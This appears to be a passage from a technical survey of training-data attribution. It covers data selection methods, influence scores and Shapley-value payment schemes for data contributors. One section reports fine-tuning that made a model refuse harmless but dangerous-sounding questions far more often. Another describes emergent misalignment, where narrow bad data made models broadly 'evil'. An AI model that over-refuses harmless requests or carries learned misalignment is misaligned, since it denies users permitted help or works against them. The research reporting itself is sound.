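*DsDm* treats selection as a prediction problem. Its method, also called DsDm, uses TRAK to estimate a linear datamodel for each target example, which gives every candidate a weight estimating its effect on that example's loss. It then averages these weights over the target examples and selects the k candidates with the lowest averages. If effects were additive, this would be the best set of size k, but like any top-k method, it can select duplicates.

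The candidates were about 217 million passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. The researchers chose targets from three tasks: completing passages (LAMBADA), answering questions about a text (SQuAD) and answering quiz questions (Jeopardy). They tested the models on 15 other benchmarks. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 38.3% when trained on the selected data and 36.3% when trained on random data. A model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on random data with twice the computation, also averaged 38.3%.

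Reading comprehension and world knowledge improved most, probably because two of the three target tasks tested similar abilities. Scores on some other benchmarks fell, including by about 3 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage. Methods that selected text resembling Wikipedia and books did no better than random selection on average, even when the researchers gave them DsDm's target tasks. Some of the text DsDm selected looked useless to a human reader, and some was near-nonsense.

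The twofold saving leaves out the computation for scoring, which needs a gradient for every candidate on each of four 125-million-parameter models. Since training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, scoring the whole pool took about three times as much computation as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. DsDm therefore saved no computation overall in this experiment. If the twofold saving also held for larger models, training a single model of about 2.4 billion parameters would save as much computation as scoring used. The models could be smaller if several used the same scores.

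### Using small models to score data for large ones

That calculation depends on whether results from small models reliably predict which data will work well for larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* tested this by training models of up to 760 million parameters on ten training sets and comparing their losses on six test sets. Across training sets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those of the largest closely, though the smaller models were trained with 175 times less computation. Some small models could be used to predict how training data would affect larger ones even on tasks where the small models' own answers were no better than guesses.

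Agreement was weaker with 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less computation than the largest. It was still good on four test sets, but less so on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Even with the 57-million-parameter models, agreement was weaker on individual SQuAD questions than on the average loss.

Comparing whole training sets is easier than ranking the examples within one. A more direct test used DsDm, with scoring models of 125 million to 760 million parameters, to select data for a 760-million-parameter model. With every selection, the model did much better on SQuAD and LAMBADA than with random data. The gain began to shrink when the scoring model used about a quarter of the final model's training computation.

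Xia and colleagues also found that scores transferred between models. They used Llama 2 7B to select data for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and compared the results with those from data each model selected for itself. In six comparisons, Llama 2 7B's selection was better three times, worse twice and equal once. Reusing one model's scores saves compute, but the result also suggests that much of what the scores measure is not specific to the final model.

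### Later comparisons with simpler methods

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared selection methods under the same conditions. For pretraining, they took a model with a billion parameters after 10,000 or 30,000 training steps and trained it for 200 more on selected web text. The table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks. It also gives the computation used, including scoring, relative to random selection.

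| Method | Basis of the score | Computation | From 10,000 steps | From 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 1 | 46.73 | 49.83 |
| BM25 | Words shared with the target | 1 | 47.49 | 50.26 |
| Rep-Sim | Similarity of internal representations | 4.3 | 47.54 | 50.23 |
| Grad-Sim | Similarity of gradients | 11 | 47.56 | 50.26 |
| MATES | Influence predicted by a small model | 1.13 | 47.76 | 50.13 |
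| EDU | Classifier for educational quality | 1.07 | 47.73 | 50.63 |

Every method beat random selection, but only by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as BM25, a standard keyword search, but did no better from 30,000 steps onward. BM25, MATES and EDU can be compared with random selection at nearly equal total computation. MATES, which is also based on influence, did slightly better than EDU in the earlier test but worse in the later one. Many of these differences are only a few tenths of a point, so they are weak evidence about which method is best.

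Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores to make each selection more varied, and the table shows each method's results with its best amount of noise. With too much or too little noise, attribution methods could do worse than random selection. They also note that methods based on the model's current state may have a larger advantage in runs longer than the 200 steps tested.

The fine-tuning experiments used Llama 3 8B, with data selected for one benchmark at a time. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RDS+ is a weighted version of representation similarity.

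| Method | Computation | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of three runs | 1 | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 |
| BM25 | 1 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| RDS+ | 6 | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Grad-Sim | 11 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 11 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

LESS scored within the range of the random runs on two benchmarks and below it on BBH. RDS+ did best on MMLU and BBH, with about half as much computation. These results may differ from the original LESS experiments because of the newer model, the different pool of data or both.

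Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, found a small advantage for LESS in tests with three runs per method. Averaged over five benchmarks, selecting 5% of the data with LESS beat random selection by 0.66 points on Llama 2 7B and 0.61 on Qwen3-4B. Selecting by text similarity gained 0.62 and 0.11 points, respectively. Results varied widely between tasks. On Llama 2 7B, LESS gained 5.1 points on TyDiQA but lost 1.9 on BBH, where it had gained 2.6 in the original tests. Training on all the data beat random selection by 2.48 points on Llama 2 7B but did 1.12 points worse on Qwen3-4B.

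### How far ahead to look

The designer of an online selector has to choose how far ahead to estimate each candidate's effect. In the earlier example of a model with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, example A had twice as much influence as example B after one training step. At a learning rate of 0.01, each later step shrinks A's effect by 10% but B's by only 0.1%, so B has more influence from the seventh later step onwards. A selector that estimates effects only one step ahead would choose A, even though B does more good in the long run.

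In their 2026 study of trajectory methods, Deng and colleagues describe this choice with a single number, K. At step t, their selector draws a random batch of candidates and estimates how leaving each one out of that step would change the model K steps later. It scores the candidate by

$$s_t^{(K)}(z)=\nabla L(z_{\text{val}},\theta_t)\cdot\dot\theta_{t+K+1}(z),$$

where $\dot\theta_{t+K+1}(z)$ is the estimated change in the parameters and $z_{\text{val}}$ is a validation example. A high score means that leaving the candidate out would raise the validation loss. The model then trains on the highest-scoring part of the batch. Setting K to 0 considers only the immediate effect, while the largest possible K covers the rest of the run.

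A larger K looks further ahead and captures more of a candidate's effect, but the errors of the linear approximation also build up, so the best K is larger at lower learning rates. On handwritten digits, Deng and colleagues tried K values of 2, 5, 10 and 25. The best was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

Online selection also matched or beat offline selection, which scores examples over a complete run and then trains again on the best ones. This held in all four tests, which covered two small image classifiers and two fine-tuning datasets for Llama 3.2-1B. K was 10 and 5 for the classifiers and only 2 for the language model. Scores that account for the AdamW optimiser also led to better selections than scores that assume plain SGD.

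Deng and colleagues don't conclude that a short horizon is always better. Offline selection may do as well or better when the learning rate is small or the run is short. The language models they tested had at most about a billion parameters.

### Reweighting and rewriting

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested whether influence scores predict how reweighting fine-tuning examples changes a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. The tests used four language models with one to seven billion parameters. The researchers ranked the examples by influence function scores and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They deleted each group or doubled its weight, retrained the model with the data in the same order, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

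The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Other weights did not produce a clearer pattern. One possible reason is that the remaining examples taught much the same behaviour. The researchers cite two earlier studies that also found little advantage over random selection. However, *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which removing high-influence examples lowered performance more than removing random ones.

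Rewriting the responses had a much larger effect. The researchers kept each selected instruction but replaced its response with one that declined to answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each retrained model declined to answer.

| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
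| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking worked better than rewriting random ones. Many of the highest- and lowest-ranked examples involved unanswerable questions, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. On OLMo 2 1B, rewriting examples chosen with influence functions also worked better than rewriting those chosen with TRAK or a plain product of gradients.

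These results show that the scores can find examples worth editing, but they do not confirm the influence estimates, which predict the effect of giving more or less weight to the original response. The poor results for reweighting don't directly contradict the gains from LESS, which changes the training set far more by keeping only 5% of the data.

Rewriting had side effects. On OLMo 2 7B, the share of refusals that were correct fell from 77% to 71% when the highest-scoring examples were rewritten, to 68% with the lowest-scoring, and to 73% with random ones. In another test, the researchers rewrote responses to make the same model refuse harmful requests. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples raised its score on the safety test HarmBench from 0.841 to 0.859. But its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

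### Scores that depend on wording

Gradients depend on wording and layout as well as meaning, so influence scores can favour candidates that merely look like the target. Gu and colleagues wrote five versions of each set of target examples, differing slightly in wording or format but not in content, and used each version to select 5% of the pool. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. For LESS, the average overlap was 48% on Llama 2 7B and 40% on Qwen3-4B, where it was only 13% for mathematics problems.

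Jiao and colleagues found a similar problem when they used attribution to look for a few unsafe examples in a large fine-tuning set. They added safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble unsafe examples in style. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered LESS's detection score from 0.627 to 0.372, where 1 is perfect. The score for WildGuard, a safety classifier, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

Gu and colleagues propose a correction called content-invariant gradient attribution (CIGA), which has three steps:

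1. Compute the updates that the reworded target examples would cause in each layer of the model. Choose the layer with the best balance between large updates and little variation across rewordings.
2. Rank the candidates by the similarity of their gradients to the target's in that layer only.
3. Combine this ranking with one based on the meaning of the text, giving more weight to meaning when rewording changes the gradients a lot.

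The chosen layers were always near the middle of the model. CIGA raised the average overlap to 58% on Llama 2 7B and 49% on Qwen3-4B, and most of the improvement came from using a single layer. It also selected better data, beating random selection by 2.11 and 1.04 points on average. Selection took 21.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 74.1 for LESS, mainly because CIGA uses one checkpoint instead of four. But CIGA did not solve the problem, since even its selections for mathematics problems on Qwen3-4B had an overlap of only 22%.

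*DeGMatch* (2026) uses a different correction for selecting reasoning data. It makes a shortlist by text similarity, then ranks the shortlist by gradients alone. Before comparing the gradients, it transforms them using the directions in which the candidates' gradients vary most. A candidate's score depends on how well its transformed gradient matches those of the five closest target examples, and on how much of that gradient lies in directions relevant to the target.

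### Scoring by internal concepts

Another way to reduce the effect of wording is to replace the target text's loss with a concept inside the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, represent a concept, such as "evil", as a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If a(x) is the activation for a query x, then v · a(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. The score of a training example z is

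$$\nabla_\theta\bigl(v\cdot a(x)\bigr)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

which is an influence function, apart from its sign convention, with the concept's strength as the measured behaviour.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They used four datasets in which half the examples were bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models less "evil", as judged by another language model. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset.

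Removing examples may have worked better here than in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* because the datasets were a clear mix of good and bad examples, which also helps top-k selection by data value.

Kowal and colleagues also tested a much simpler score, v · a(z), which measures how strongly the concept is present in the training example. It needs no gradients and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian it also needs. The simpler score worked well when the bad data resembled the behaviour in the test, but sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with wrong solutions.

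The simple score did best on real fine-tuning data. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations in a public dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simple score ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

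## Can data values decide how much contributors are paid?

Data values can divide a sum of money among contributors, but only after someone has chosen a learning algorithm, a measure of performance and a way to treat very small datasets. Reasonable choices can lead to very different payments. Contributors can also raise their own payments without improving the model, for example by submitting the same data twice.

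The case for paying by contribution is that companies profit from data other people supply, and equal payments would give as much to someone who supplied noise as to someone whose records the model depends on. The Shapley value seems to solve this problem because it divides the model's full value according to what each person's data add.

Ghorbani and Zou, who proposed using Shapley values to pay people for their data, stressed that data have no universal value. A patient's record may be worth more for predicting whether someone will develop heart disease than for predicting at what age. Its value also depends on the learning algorithm and on everyone else's data. They considered this dependence desirable, but it means that a price applies only to one combination of task, algorithm and dataset.

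### From a performance score to money

Suppose a buyer divides $1,200 among the contributors of the 1, the 2 and the 6 in the three-number model, in proportion to each number's Shapley value. The table shows the payments under three definitions of utility.

| Measure of error | Prediction with no data | Payment for the 1 | Payment for the 2 | Payment for the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0 | $275 | $462.50 | $462.50 |
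| Square root of that average | 0 | $253 | $446 | $501 |
| Average squared error | 2 | −$350 | $775 | $775 |

Taking the square root never changes which of two models is better, but it changes the payments. Changing what a model with no data predicts affects them much more. If that prediction is 2, a model trained on the 1 alone does worse than a model with no data, and the contributor of the 1 owes $350. If the buyer waived that debt, the other two payments would exceed the budget.

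Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied such choices on real data. Ideally, the utility of a group's data would be the money the group could earn with it alone, but nobody can observe that amount directly. Estimating it requires assumptions, such as how much a false alarm costs relative to the benefit of a correct detection.

Small subsets cause another problem. For example, ordinary linear regression with 100 measurements per record has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records. An analyst could defensibly switch to another method for those subsets or treat them as worthless. The choice can affect the data values because the Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight.

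Diehl and Wilson treated all subsets below a certain size as if they contained no data, and varied the cut-off from zero to 10% of the dataset. On a credit dataset, changing the cut-off could change the median contributor's payment by about five times the average payment, and some payments by up to 15 times the average, even though the model trained on the full dataset stayed the same.

### Which values depend least on the measure

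*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compares data values based on accuracy with values based on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Both are common measures for the same classification tasks. The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings produced by the two sets of values for six of the paper's eight datasets.

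| Dataset | Shapley | Beta(4,1) Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, the two Shapley rankings disagreed on the order of nearly three-quarters of pairs. Banzhaf rankings changed least on every dataset except "Pol". They were also the most stable in nearly all of the researchers' wider tests, which measured how much the utility could change before a given number of pairs swapped places.

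The Titanic data suggest why. For a given test set, accuracy and F1 both depend only on the share of cases the model correctly labels positive and the share it labels positive at all. On the Titanic data, the training examples' contributions to these two shares were most closely aligned in medium-sized subsets, which get most of the Banzhaf weight. On the breast cancer data, the contributions were closely aligned at every subset size, so all three values were stable.

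These experiments used only 100 training examples per classification dataset. Diehl and Wilson found a smaller advantage. In their tests, Banzhaf rankings were much more stable than Shapley rankings when the treatment of small subsets changed, but the two were about equally unstable when the researchers transformed the performance score or changed the cost of false alarms.

### Averaging over other people's data

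A contributor's payment can also depend on who else takes part. In the earlier game with three clients, client 1 has a Shapley value of 1/3. Without client 2, who holds the same data, client 1's value would be 2/3.

This is awkward for a market, because a seller may calculate a price using one dataset and sell to a buyer who has another. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, proposed averaging over the datasets that an example might have joined. Its distributional Shapley value is the average Shapley value it would have in a dataset of m examples if the others were a random sample from some population. This equals

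$$\nu(z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\bigr],$$

where S is a random sample whose size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m − 1.

For example, suppose the task is to estimate a population's mean, and the utility falls as the squared error of the estimate grows. Each example then gets an equal share of the expected utility, plus an adjustment that depends on its distance from the true mean. The adjustment is positive if the example is closer than average and negative if it is farther away.

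Ghorbani and colleagues proved that if swapping similar examples has little effect on the utility, then similar examples have similar values, and an example's value changes little between similar populations. In a simulated market, a broker used these values as prices, and the data were worth about as much to several buyers with different datasets as the broker had claimed.

The averaged values still depend on the algorithm, the performance measure and the population. They also do not reflect the particular dataset that produced the model, so someone whose unusual records corrected a gap in that dataset may get little credit if most other datasets would not have had the gap. The values add up to the model's utility only on average, so a buyer with a fixed budget would still need to rescale them.

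### Valuing whole datasets

Most contributors to a large model would supply a whole dataset, such as a hospital's records. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out what happens to the Shapley value of one dataset as the number of sources, I, grows. With many sources, it is approximately

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}}{I}.$$

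Here $n_i$ is the size of the dataset and $\bar n$ is the average size. The number $c_i$ measures how the utility would start to change if the overall mix of data shifted towards this dataset. It is positive if the dataset differs from the others in a useful way and negative if the difference is harmful.

For a dataset of average size, the factor multiplying $c_i$ is about 0.052 with 100 sources and 0.0075 with 1,000, so having ten times as many sources cuts the value to about a seventh. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/I, only slightly faster than the value, so the formula may still be rough with a realistic number of sources.

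The result assumes that the other sources are independent draws from one population and that the utility depends smoothly on the mix of data, but not on the amount. A dataset with exactly the typical mix therefore has a $c_i$ of zero, however large it is, even though more data of the same kind often improves a model in practice. The formula also rewards copying, because duplicating every record in a dataset doubles $n_i$ without changing its mix.

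### How copies raise a payment

*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives a simple example of how copying data can raise a seller's payment. Two sellers hold identical data, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one submits a second copy under another name, each of the three entries is worth 1/3, and the copier receives 2/3 of the total. For data worth $1,200, the copier would get $800 instead of $600, and the honest seller would get $400. If the copier submitted ten entries and the honest seller one, the copier would get about $1,091.

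Copying can also increase the payment for data that nobody else has. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved that submitting one extra copy never lowers a contributor's total Shapley value if data have diminishing returns. In one of their examples, a contributor adds an average of 3 to a group of no others, 2 to one other and 1 to two others. The Shapley value is

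$$\tfrac13(3)+\tfrac13(2)+\tfrac13(1)=2.$$

After the contributor submits a copy, each entry adds something only if it arrives before the other. The first of two entries tends to arrive earlier than a single entry would, when fewer other contributors are present. The total for both entries is therefore

$$\tfrac12(3)+\tfrac13(2)+\tfrac16(1)=\tfrac73.$$

The model is no better, so the extra 1/3 comes out of the other contributors' payments.

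The total Banzhaf value is 2 with or without the copy, and further copies reduce it. But this protection can disappear when a buyer divides a fixed sum. In the example with two identical sellers, each seller's Banzhaf value is 1/2 before copying, and each of the three entries is worth 1/4 afterwards. The copier's total is still 1/2, but the honest seller's has fallen to 1/4. If the buyer then scales the values to add up to $1,200, the copier gets $800, the same as with the Shapley value.

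Paying contributors by leave-one-out effects removes the incentive to copy, because any entry with a duplicate has a value of zero. It would also let someone reduce an honest seller's payment to zero by submitting the same data.

Another option is to change the utility. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested this with two parties who supplied images of handwritten digits. One of them added four copies of its dataset. With accuracy as the utility, the copier's total Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. With a utility designed to resist copying, the two parties' totals stayed equal.

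### Splitting one source into several

Valuing each source as a whole takes less computation than valuing every example, and the earlier evidence suggests group scores tend to be more stable. But if payment is based on group scores, a source can earn more by splitting into several. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to setting up shell companies.

Suppose one batch of data is worth 6, two equal batches are worth 9 together, and three are worth 10 together. Source A has one batch and source B has two. If each source counts as a single player, their Shapley values are 3.5 and 6.5. If B registers its batches under separate names, each of the three players has a value of 10/3, so B's total rises to 6.67 and A's falls to 3.33.

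Lee, Tang and colleagues recommend adding up the Shapley values of a source's individual examples instead. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of the Shapley axioms and keeps a source's value the same however the others divide their data. Their algorithm estimates the sum without valuing each example first. The rule prevents a source from gaining by splitting its data, but not by copying it, since every copy counts as another example.

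### Who can distort the scores

Hospitals and other organisations can train a model together by sharing model updates instead of their records, but this makes it harder to check what each one contributed. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant can substantially inflate its measured contribution while leaving the model's accuracy almost unchanged. Most honest participants' shares fell, and checks for unusual updates did not catch the manipulation. A buyer therefore can't assume that the scores haven't been manipulated just because the model works well.

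*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes another way to inflate data values in shared training. It proposes Truth-Shapley, a modified data value designed to make honesty the best strategy for participants.

The person who calculates the values can also manipulate them. Diehl and Wilson show that someone could try many defensible utilities and choose the one that favours a particular group, often with little extra computation. Publishing the chosen utility would not reveal this, because it might look reasonable. They suggest that contributors could agree on the utility, or that regulators could limit the options. Fixing the utility before anyone sees the values would also make this kind of search harder.

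### The privacy cost of finding out

People have to disclose their data before a buyer can decide that the data are worth nothing. Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025) studied this problem in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, using Yelp reviews and a classifier that predicted which reviews readers would find helpful.

They imagined a union that holds its members' reviews and releases them to a buyer with random noise added. The noise limits what the buyer can learn about any one review, but each new noisy copy reveals a little more. The privacy budget measures how much disclosure the union allows.

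The buyer aimed for a validation accuracy of 69.6%. When selecting reviews at random, the buyer needed nearly all of them to reach that target reliably within 100 rounds of noisy copies. When selecting by Shapley value, the buyer could reach it with as little as 10% of the reviews. But to estimate the values reliably, the buyer first needed about ten rounds of noisy copies of every review. If the buyer then paid only for the selected 10%, the contributors of the other 90% would have lost some privacy without being paid for it.

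Mesana and colleagues conclude that every member should get a minimum payment, whatever their data are worth. Without one, members who expect to be paid nothing have a reason to withhold data or add extra noise. A minimum payment also compensates members for a cost that the Shapley value does not include, since the Shapley value measures only what their data add to the model.

### Payment schemes in 2025 and 2026

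The clearest examples of payment schemes that use attribution come from music. In September 2025, the Swedish rights society STIM introduced a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs in return for royalties, according to Reuters' *Sweden launches AI music licence to protect songwriters* (2025). STIM represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers. Desmarais (2025) reported that STIM had signed an agreement with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that generates music, and that another company, Sureel, would supply the technology to trace each generated song to earlier works.

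STIM shares payments for training equally among all the works in the licence, so these payments don't depend on data values. Payments for generated music depend on which works influenced each song. Where attribution is unreliable, STIM bases these payments on how the service used the works in its training data. STIM describes attribution as "relatively new and untested". The scheme began as a pilot with a limited number of works, according to RouteNote.

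The licence requires a neutral third party to carry out the attribution, and CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* describes its revenues as auditable in real time. Using an outside provider makes it harder for an AI company to adjust the scores in its own favour. But an audit can only show whether the provider followed the agreed method, not whether that method measures influence accurately.

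In July 2026, the Canadian rights society SOCAN announced a partnership with Musical AI, a company that reports which licensed recordings and compositions influenced a generated song. The partnership does not yet create a royalty system, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026).

These schemes need to distinguish influence from similarity. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* explains that attribution tries to establish which works caused a result, while copyright detection looks for resemblance. Music Business Worldwide's *What does an attribution engine actually do?* warns that simple similarity methods can reward quantity over quality and miss a famous riff when it appears in another genre. But measuring causal influence directly would require retraining the model on subsets of its data, which *Computational Copyright*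 (2023) considers infeasible for the music royalties it proposes.

The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution "need only be fit-for-purpose", because royalty systems already rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules. This is a good reason not to demand perfect scores. However, a sample of radio broadcasts estimates the total number of plays, which someone could in principle count. The closest equivalent for influence is the effect of retraining the model without a song, which is usually too small to measure reliably and can change with the random seed. Rights holders can still agree to use a rough score, but they can't check it against a simple count.
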